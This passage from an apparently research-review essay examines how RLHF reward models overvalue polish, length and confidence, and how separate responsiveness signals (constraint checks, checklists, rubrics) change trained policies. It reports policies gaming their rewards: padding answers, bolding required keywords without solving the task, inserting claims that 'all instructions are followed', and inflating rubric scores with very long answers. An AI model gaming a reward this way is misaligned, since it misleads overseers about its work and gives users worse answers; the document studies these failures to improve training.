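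HelpSteer2's individual ratings could show how much of the correlation between helpfulness and correctness comes from each annotator's own impression of the response or reading of the request. If one annotator's helpfulness ratings predict another's correctness ratings almost as well as they predict the first annotator's own, most of the correlation comes from the responses or from impressions that annotators share. If they predict the other annotator's ratings much less well, most of it comes from individual impressions or readings.

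Detecting a shared halo requires an experiment like Hosking and colleagues' test with mismatched responses. To test the effect of polish, a developer could rewrite the letter to the landlord in clumsy English without changing what it says and give the two versions to different annotators. Both versions do the same amount of the task, so if the polished one got a higher correctness rating, the difference would come from the writing.

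## What training on the mixed score does to responses

If annotators overvalue polish, a reward model will probably learn to overvalue it too. Training a policy on that model's scores won't necessarily make it less responsive to requests, because polish and responsiveness can improve together. The outcome depends on how much weight the score gives each quality, and on whether improving one worsens the other in the responses the policy can write.

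### Picking the best of 16 responses

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is to have a language model write several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes 16, and the score is

reward = 0.3 × responsiveness + 0.954 × quality

Measure both qualities in standard deviations from the language model's average response to the prompt, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three steps give the expected gain from keeping the top response:

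1. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The winning reward therefore stands out by that much.
2. If responsiveness has a correlation of c with the reward, a response whose reward is 1 standard deviation above average will be c standard deviations above average in responsiveness, on average.
3. The expected gain in responsiveness is therefore 1.766 × c. The gain in quality is 1.766 times quality's own correlation with the reward.

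These correlations depend on ρ, the correlation between responsiveness and quality:

c for responsiveness = (0.3 + 0.954ρ) / √(1 + 0.572ρ)

c for quality = (0.954 + 0.3ρ) / √(1 + 0.572ρ)

If the two qualities are independent, ρ is 0 and the correlations equal the weights, 0.3 and 0.954. If ρ is −0.5, the top of the first fraction becomes 0.3 − 0.477, or −0.177, and the bottom becomes 0.845. Responsiveness then has a correlation of −0.21 with the score, even though its weight in the score is positive.

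| Correlation between responsiveness and quality | Change in responsiveness | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.21 | +1.72 |
| 0 | +0.53 | +1.68 |
| −0.5 | −0.37 | +1.68 |

In the last case, the reward still rises by about 1.5, so a developer who watched only the reward would see a clear improvement.

Responsiveness falls only if the correlation between the two qualities is below −0.3/0.954, or about −0.31. The fall also depends on the score weighting them unequally, because with equal weights, picking the highest-scoring response would never lower responsiveness, however negative the correlation.

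The weights here are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that both qualities follow normal distributions and that the score is a fixed weighted sum. A real reward model can change the weights with the prompt. The sign of the correlation between the two qualities probably varies between requests too. A capable model may be better at both, and HelpSteer's annotators tended to rate coherent responses as more helpful. But the tenant wanted a two-sentence message, and each courtesy that makes the letter more gracious also takes it further over the limit. A trade-off is most likely where a request contains constraints like this length limit.

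Reinforcement learning can also lower responsiveness while raising quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under the RLHF objective when features follow normal distributions and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each feature's average shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by the objective's penalty weight, β. If responsiveness and quality have a correlation of −0.5, responsiveness changes by −0.177/β and quality by +0.804/β, so a weaker penalty makes responsiveness fall further.

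### How length took over the reward

Much of the evidence about what policies learn to exploit concerns length, because a program can measure it. Length is only a rough proxy for polish, since some users want a detailed answer.

In the classic study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, far weaker than today's, on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they grouped responses by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

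| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response was longer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The first two rows show reward models learning a strong preference for length from labels that only mildly favour it. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response would match the annotators only 56% of the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the models had low confidence on most pairs. When their confidence was high, they mostly favoured the longer response, including when it was the wrong choice.

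The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned rewards. The simulated annotators were language models and may have favoured longer responses. But a preference for length can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the policy trained for length also did better than choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model, even though the chosen responses were longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

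Balancing the training data so that the preferred response was as likely to be shorter as longer gave mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter responses than the starting model and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

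Adding comparisons with responses taken from other prompts, an idea *RRM* later developed, worked better. It lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. Training the reward model to use the prompt apparently made it rely less on length, even though the training didn't explicitly penalize length.

### A separate output for length

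Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for everything else. Training fits the sum of the two outputs to annotators' choices, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It also adds

|correlation of the second output with length| − correlation of the first output with length

so the loss is lowest when the first output tracks length perfectly and the second is unrelated to it. A further term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other one.

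On a test set in which annotators had preferred the longer response 66% of the time, the method almost eliminated the correlation with length and lowered overall accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The overall figure hides a large difference between two kinds of pair:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred response was longer | Accuracy when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% |
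| Length output removed | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When annotators preferred the shorter response, both the standard model and the corrected one were wrong more often than right. Removing the correlation with length therefore didn't train the model to detect what made those shorter responses better.

The policies did improve. Eight students compared responses of similar average length from policies trained with each method. They preferred those from *ODIN*, and the margin grew with length. The similar lengths make this a fairer test than most, because the students couldn't have preferred *ODIN*'s responses just for being shorter.

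*ODIN* shows that two outputs can share one reward model with little loss of accuracy, but length is unusually easy to separate. Chen and colleagues assume that the developer can supply a target for every output except one. A token count provides the target for length, but no such count exists for responsiveness. The output they keep is still a mixed score, so the polished letter to the landlord could earn points for its tone and organisation.

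### Correcting for many features at once

Length is one of several features that reward models overvalue. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and also favoured the styles of particular language models. Researchers call such features shortcuts, because they let a model predict annotators' choices without judging what the annotators cared about. Shortcuts contribute mostly to the prompt-free reward.

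In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) correct for several shortcuts together. Their loss penalises any correlation between the reward and features such as length or tone. It also requires a larger reward gap when two responses have similar shortcut features, so the model learns more from pairs in which length and tone can't explain the annotator's choice. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also targets several biases, including ones that a simple correlation would miss.

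These approaches need a list of features. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead test how far each training label depends on presentation:

1. Before training, simple rules produce edited copies of the preferred response, for example with headings and bullet points removed, repetition cut or confident phrases toned down.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the copies against the rejected response.
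3. The pair gets a sensitivity score, which rises with the average change in the reward gap and with the share of copies that now lose to the rejected response.
4. The pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is 1 minus its sensitivity, but never less than 0.1.

The researchers trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3-Preference and tested them on RM-Bench, whose Hard part pairs a correct response with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. With the correction, accuracy on the Hard part rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, while accuracy on the Easy part stayed at about 90%. Guessing would score 50%, so style had biased the smaller model toward wrong responses, and the correction only brought it up to chance. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model improved from 63.5% to 66.1%, while the larger one gained only 0.1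 points.

The timing of the sensitivity scores made a large difference. Calculating them once, before training, lowered accuracy on the Hard part to 38.5%, below the accuracy from ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts, so its scores can't identify which labels will teach it shortcuts. Recalculating the scores throughout training increased computation by about 12%.

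*DynaCF* edits responses without taking the request into account. If a user asks for a bulleted list and the annotator prefers the response that has one, removing the bullets removes what the user asked for. The reward gap should shrink in that case, but *DynaCF* would treat the change as evidence of a shortcut and give less weight to a good label. Its safeguards require an edited copy to share enough words with the original, and they protect numbers in mathematics and code, but they don't check whether the copy still does the task. Kim, Oh and Lee also use altered responses in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, creating pairs meant to separate content from verbosity. Any method of this kind has to decide which changes of form matter to the user, and it can only do that by using the request.

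### Signs of good writing and good writing

The calculation with 16 responses assumes that the mixed score at least improves the writing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this with a test called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models wrote stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other pieces in English and Chinese. The researchers discarded responses with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear violations of the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The test consists of 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on which piece was better, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths weren't too different.

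Four standard reward models chose the better piece 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time. Of three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, one reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50% and 63%.

A correlation of about 0.085 between reward and writing quality would produce an accuracy of 52.7% if both were normally distributed and the pairs were random. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 responses would then improve the writing by 1.766 × 0.085, or about 0.15 standard deviations, instead of the 1.68 in the earlier calculation. The true improvement could be even smaller, because the annotators saw a clear difference in every pair and random pairs should be harder to judge.

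The average may be unreliable. One of the four models was built to judge mathematics, and its English results are almost identical to another model's in each genre, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out both sets of English results raises the average to about 55%. A third model scored 62.6% in English, which is well above chance for 1,200 pairs. The pairs were also only loosely matched for length. Preferred English pieces averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, which should have helped any reward model that scored longer pieces higher, so the low scores are more surprising.

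The test also leaves out much of what general response quality means. The researchers removed pieces with bad grammar, which reward models may well be good at noticing. But the standard models seem unable to recognise the better of two competent pieces. They may reward signs of good writing, such as tidy formatting, fluent sentences and a confident tone, without being able to tell whether the writing is good.

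In the landlord example, the policy may learn to add courtesies and smooth transitions because those features earned points elsewhere, and the tenant may end up with a message that is no more useful or better written. The signs of quality, rather than quality itself, would then be displacing responsiveness, and in creative work they would displace real quality too. A developer who splits the score in two therefore can't assume that the quality score is sound. It might need better judgments of its own, and for a short story those judgments may matter more than the responsiveness score.

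### Pressure that moves elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues make the most serious objection to correcting one feature at a time. After a developer removes one way for a policy to raise its reward, training still pushes the policy to raise it, and the policy may do so through another unwanted feature. They call this reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter policy against a strong reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token. They did four training runs with no penalty, four with a weaker penalty, and four with a stronger one. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the stronger penalty.

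| | No length penalty | Strong length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have considered the penalty a success.

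A length penalty may discourage hedging simply because hedges add words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy too, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

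Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows exactly how good every response is. Suppose a score adds up length, confidence and true quality, and a developer removes length. If the three are unrelated in the test set, the test results will be the same whatever policy the developer later trains. But length and true quality may be correlated among the policy's own responses. If that correlation is r, removing length changes average true quality by −r/β, so quality rises if the policy's longer responses tend to be worse and falls if they tend to be better.

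The problem also occurs in practice. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing length bias by adjusting a trained reward model's scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average correlation between reward and length across a set of general prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter in RLHF, the four strongest models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias towards longer ones.

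Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested *DynaCF* only on fixed sets of responses and didn't train a policy. Convincing evidence would require training a policy, or picking the best of many responses, and then measuring the quality of the results and whether other unwanted features have changed.

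### Does the objection apply to responsiveness?

Lamparth and colleagues define substitution as a change in some other feature that has no value in itself, so a shift towards features that people really want doesn't count. Penalising length still allows training to increase any other feature in the score, whereas rewarding responsiveness steers the policy towards something the user asked for.

The best-of-16 calculation shows the difference. Suppose the score is 0.3 times responsiveness plus 0.675 times each of length and confidence, all independent. A developer could remove length from the score or triple the weight on responsiveness:

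| Score | Change in responsiveness | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.53 | +1.19 | +1.19 |
| Length removed | +0.72 | 0 | +1.61 |
| Weight on responsiveness tripled | +1.21 | +0.91 | +0.91 |

Removing length mostly increases the selection for confidence, while giving responsiveness more weight reduces the selection for both unwanted features. The contrast is sharp partly because 16 responses allow only limited selection. In reinforcement learning with a fixed β, selecting more strongly for one feature doesn't weaken the selection for other, independent features. A larger weight on responsiveness would still raise responsiveness, but the policy would become just as long-winded and confident as it would with a smaller weight.

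The objection is therefore a reason not to penalise single features, and it applies equally to a developer who separates the scores only to subtract the quality score. It is weaker against adding a direct measure of responsiveness, but it still applies because the policy is trained on the measured score. If annotators give assertive responses too much credit for doing the task, tripling the weight on their judgments would also strengthen the reward for sounding confident.

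## Training with a separate signal for doing what was asked

Several research groups have trained policies on a separate measure of whether a response does what was asked. The measure came from annotators who marked errors, programs that checked constraints, or AI judges with a checklist. The policies usually got better at following instructions. But a policy trained only on such a measure can get worse in other ways, and in two experiments adding an ordinary preference reward limited the decline.

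### Three reward models for one answer

An early example is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The policy wrote fairly long answers to factual questions, using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked the errors in each answer and assigned each one to one of three categories. The researchers then trained a reward model for each category.

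| Error | What the reward model scores | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

Annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which parts of an answer contained one. They also agreed more on each kind of error than on which of two answers was better. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same time as comparing four answers to a question.

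These categories don't match the division between responsiveness and quality. Missing information is a failure of responsiveness, but the first category combines irrelevance, which is also a failure of responsiveness, with repetition and incoherence, which are faults of writing. None of the three models rewarded good style. To keep the answers fluent, Wu and colleagues relied on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

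They also trained a policy on a single preference score, based on the same annotators' choices. That policy made fewer factual errors than the starting model but more errors of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The policy with three rewards did better than the single-score policy on all three categories. For overall quality, annotators preferred the three-reward policy's answer on 30.5% of questions and the single-score policy's on 24.5%, with the rest tied. With 200 questions, that is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

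Changing the weight on the first reward model, while keeping the other two fixed, changed what the policy wrote. The scores below come from the reward models themselves:

| Weight on relevance | Parts free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 110 |

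The way the rewards add up helps explain this pattern. At the standard weights, a policy that adds a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas gains 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for irrelevance, a net gain of 0.2. Raising the relevance weight to 0.4 halves that gain, and lowering it to 0.2 increases the gain to 0.3. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages.

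A developer with separate rewards can choose how to balance directness and thoroughness. But a separate penalty for irrelevance doesn't stop the policy from padding its answers if padding raises another reward by more than the penalty.

### Constraints that a program can check

A program can check whether a response follows some types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, without human judgment. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test with about 500 prompts and 25 such types of instruction. The same kind of program can supply a reward during training.

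In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint without learning to follow constraints in general. They wrote 58 new types for a test called IFBench and another 29 for training. Each training prompt combines an ordinary request with one or more constraints, and the reward is a weighted count of the constraints the response meets.

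The table shows results for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the policy's responses over another model's on general requests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

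Trained on constraint checks alone, the policy improved greatly on constraints it had never seen, but lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points.

The policy's responses lost substance as well as polish. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also required certain keywords, at least six highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The policy responded by repeating the keywords in bold. The program could count words but couldn't check whether the response solved the problem.

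Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the prompts with the constraints removed, and it rated the starting model's responses higher than the trained model's. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since a summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet will probably be poor. But difficult constraints can't explain the drop on AlpacaEval, which uses ordinary requests.

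The researchers' remedy was to add a general reward model. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or below
- V if V is zero or negative

The threshold of 7 was roughly the reward model's average score. A response that fails every constraint gets no reward for a high preference score, so the letter's polish couldn't make up for breaking the two-sentence limit. The message about cats and dogs would pass the check, but the reward model should give it a low score, which would presumably reduce its reward from 1 to 0.5.

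Adding the preference reward restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the improvement on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than 5. The preference reward may not be the only cause, because that run used half as many responses per prompt as the standard setup, and another run with constraint checks alone reached only 30.6 on IFBench. The experiment shows that a general reward can protect general quality, but not how much it reduces constraint-following.

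### A checklist for each request

Most of what people ask for is beyond a simple program. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests. Their method has four steps:

1. Several small models write responses of varying quality to the request.
2. A larger model reads the responses and lists the ways one could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
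3. The policy writes two new responses. An AI judge scores each response on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores. If a program can check the item exactly, they average its verdict with the judge's score.
4. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one in a training pair. The policy learns directly from these pairs, without a separate reward model.

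The researchers used only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. For the tenant's request, a checklist might give these scores:

| Question | Weight | Well-written message | Clumsy message | Polished letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say that the rent will be late? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Does it say by three days? | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Is it two sentences long? | 70 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
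| Is it suitable to send to the landlord? | 40 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 100 | 93 | 13 |

The well-written message scores higher than the clumsy one only because of the last question, which is partly about tone. Without that question, the checklist would not reward the policy for writing good English.

In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They therefore added the same item to every checklist to check whether the response addresses the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

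The experiment compared checklists with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same AI judge giving one overall score. All the policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the table, the first three tests measure how well a policy follows constraints, and the last two use general requests.

| Source of feedback | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
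|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| AI judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists did best on all three constraint tests, and the policy improved on the general tests too. The comparison with the overall AI judge suggests that the improvement came from the checklist and not just from using a large model as judge. Checklists also helped with more than format. On FollowBench's content constraints, such as requiring the answer to consider a second issue, they raised the score from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8.

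However, the paper's title overstates its results. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Part of its AlpacaEval lead came from longer responses, but it was still ahead, 41.5 to 37.1, after adjusting for length. A single reward model was therefore still the better guide to what the AI judges liked overall.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter method from Meta in *AdvancedIF*. They trained one model to write checklists like those of human experts and another to judge responses against those checklists. The policy gets a reward of 1 if its response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. On a new test with expert-written criteria, the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The researchers measured only instruction following, so they could have missed a loss of quality like the one on AlpacaEval.

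This policy also learned to exploit the reward by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The researchers retrained the judge and added two criteria to every checklist, one against such claims and one against responses that break off. Both teams started with criteria specific to the request and later added general ones.

Complicated requests are still difficult for stronger models. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of 75 tasks. Training on such tasks seems to teach a fairly general skill. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training a 120-billion-parameter model only on single requests with complex constraints raised its score on a test of longer conversations by 8.3 points.

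### What the user leaves unsaid

Suppose the assistant wrote, "My rent will be three days late this month. I spent it on a holiday." The message meets every constraint the tenant stated, but the tenant would be unwise to send it. A checklist based only on the request's wording would miss the problem.

Developers can ask a language model to fill in unstated requirements. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model read each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for a good response. It labelled each criterion "essential" (weight 1.0), "important" (0.7), "optional" (0.3) or "pitfall" (0.9). The questions were about medicine and science, where people often don't know what a good answer needs to include.

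The researchers tested several rewards on HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to score medical conversations:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

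Rubrics helped, but so did showing the judge a good answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on human preferences, and HealthBench may favour rubrics because it also uses them.

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. This worked better overall than scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores. Gunjal and colleagues' results therefore support writing out what a request needs, but not necessarily keeping separate scores.

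Long lists of desirable content can also make responses worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions using a rubric and a fairly reliable AI judge. Three stronger models then compared its responses with the starting model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they weren't.

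Training with a reward built from criteria for each request made responses more complete (+1.07 on a 7-point scale) but less relevant (−1.10), less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and nobody can list everything a response should leave out. The AI judges' preference for the starting model's shorter responses is more convincing because such judges often favour long ones.

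*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar failure to how the criteria are added up. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The policy learned to exploit this during training. Its answers became four times as long, and its score on the detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Giving credit only when all the criteria in a related group were met and none of the listed failures occurred raised the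 score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the starting model's 54.1.

The damage depends on the task. For creative and other writing, two AI judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained policy to the starting model. For dialogue, one judge preferred the starting model 24% of the time and the other 45%. Responses don't always get longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on a few hundred of Meta's instruction-following prompts made responses 33% shorter, while the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Those prompts often limit length or forbid something, so extra material is more likely to lose points.

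### Rubrics and a preference reward on the same policy

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on chat requests, using as the reward a rubric for each request, a Skywork reward model trained on preferences, or both. The table shows average scores late in training on a newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.8 |
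| Rubric | 67.4 |
| Rubric, with its categories balanced | 72.5 |
| Preference reward | 77.1 |
| Rubric plus preference reward | 78.1 |
| Rubric plus what it leaves out of the preference reward | 79.6 |

The preference reward alone beat the rubric alone by almost 10 points on Arena-Hard. That benchmark relies on an AI judge's overall preference, which gives an advantage to a reward model trained on overall preferences. But the rubric policy's scores on conciseness criteria also fell as its total score rose, and its responses became 38% longer between steps 400 and 600.

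These rubrics included criteria for both style and instruction following, but the style criteria carried less weight. Balancing the categories helped, but not enough to match the preference reward. A policy can therefore fail to learn good writing even when the reward includes it, if other criteria are more numerous or easier to meet.

For the last row, Xia and colleagues kept only the part of the preference score that they estimated the rubric scores could not predict. This remainder is close to a separate score for general quality, because it covers what people like about a response beyond meeting the listed criteria. It could also contain mistakes that people share, such as giving too much credit for polish. The advantage over adding the two rewards was 1.5 points on one test with one small policy, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

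### Separate graders in NVIDIA's recent models

NVIDIA uses separate graders to train its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists instruction following and chat as separate training environments, alongside others such as mathematics and programming. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA first trained the model on tasks with checkable answers and applied RLHF in a later stage. By October, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it was doing both at once and sending each response to the verifier or reward model for its environment.

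This arrangement grades different kinds of request differently, rather than scoring separate qualities of each response. If the landlord request were in the instruction-following environment, the grader might check only that the message had two sentences. In the chat environment, a reward model would judge the message as a whole. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a language model as that reward model. It reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA then adds a conciseness bonus only to responses of sufficient quality.

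The same report gives a practical reason to measure instruction following separately, even if the reward is a single score. NVIDIA tried RLHF with the model in two modes, reasoning before it answered and answering directly. Training in both modes slightly improved some test results but made the model significantly worse at following instructions, so NVIDIA used only the reasoning mode for RLHF. An average over all the tests could have hidden this decline.

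The reward in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to separating qualities within one response. A response earns credit for meeting criteria about the main purpose of the request, which are weighted 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 depending on how serious a failure would be. Criteria about mistakes to avoid can only subtract from the total, which can't fall below zero. Under a reward like this, a letter to the landlord that never mentioned the late rent would earn nothing for being free of mistakes.

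## Collecting the two judgments separately

A separate score for responsiveness requires human judgments that good writing can't easily sway. Research on search assessors and preference annotators suggests how to collect them, although nobody seems to have tested all the methods together. The data should also show how much users care about responsiveness and about general quality, and that depends heavily on which pairs of responses people compare.

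### A protocol for annotators

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write a short narrative for each request, saying what the person wants and listing the parts a response must cover.
2. Assign responsiveness and quality to different annotators.
3. Hide the request from the quality annotators, unless they need it to judge the writing.
4. Have the responsiveness annotators highlight the text that meets each part of the request, or mark the part as missing.
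5. Mix in control responses for which the developer already knows the right answer.
6. For selected pairs, have a third group choose the response they would rather receive.
7. Keep every annotator's answers, not just the average or the majority.

For the landlord request, the narrative might read: "The tenant wants a message they can send without editing. It must be two sentences long and say that the rent will be three days late. An apology is optional." Ideally, the person who made the request writes the narrative, as TREC's assessors do for their own topics. Without a narrative, annotators may imagine different people making the same request.

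The list of parts should come from the request, not the responses. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compares two tools that use a language model to break a search query into smaller points. One works from the query alone, while the other extracts points from documents already known to be relevant. The first avoids bias from those documents but can miss points that the model fails to generate. For preference data, missing points is probably the smaller risk, since a list based on the polished letter might include a flexible payment arrangement that the tenant never asked for.

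The list should also be short. For *Factors affecting relevance judgment*, Chu (2011) surveyed participants in the 2007 TREC Legal track about 80 factors from earlier research. Topicality remained a primary criterion. Chu advises giving assessors fewer than ten factors, because short-term memory is limited and assessors may ignore or inadequately consider some factors on a longer list. Dividing the work between two groups makes this limit easier to meet.

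Asking one person to make the two judgments separately is cheaper. Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen (2017) did this in *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists*, where assessors judged both the relevance and the credibility of documents. But Hosking and colleagues gave a similar instruction, and their annotators still judged responses to be more self-contradictory when the responses were paired with the wrong prompt. Annotators can't make this mistake if they rate quality without ever seeing the request.

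Annotators who score quality without seeing the request still need to know who the reader is, so the developer could tell them that the text is "a message from a tenant to a landlord" without saying what it should contain. Some requests need an exception, such as one for dialogue in broken English. Having annotators judge a sample both with and without the request would show how often hiding it changes the quality score.

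Hiding the request doesn't stop good prose from influencing the responsiveness annotators, who have to read the response. Having them highlight the words that fulfill the request may help, because they can't rely on an impression alone. INEX's assessors highlighted relevant text more reliably than they graded it. The polished letter has nothing to highlight for "the rent will be late". An annotator looking for the length of the delay should also be more likely to notice that a message says five days instead of three, although this is untested.

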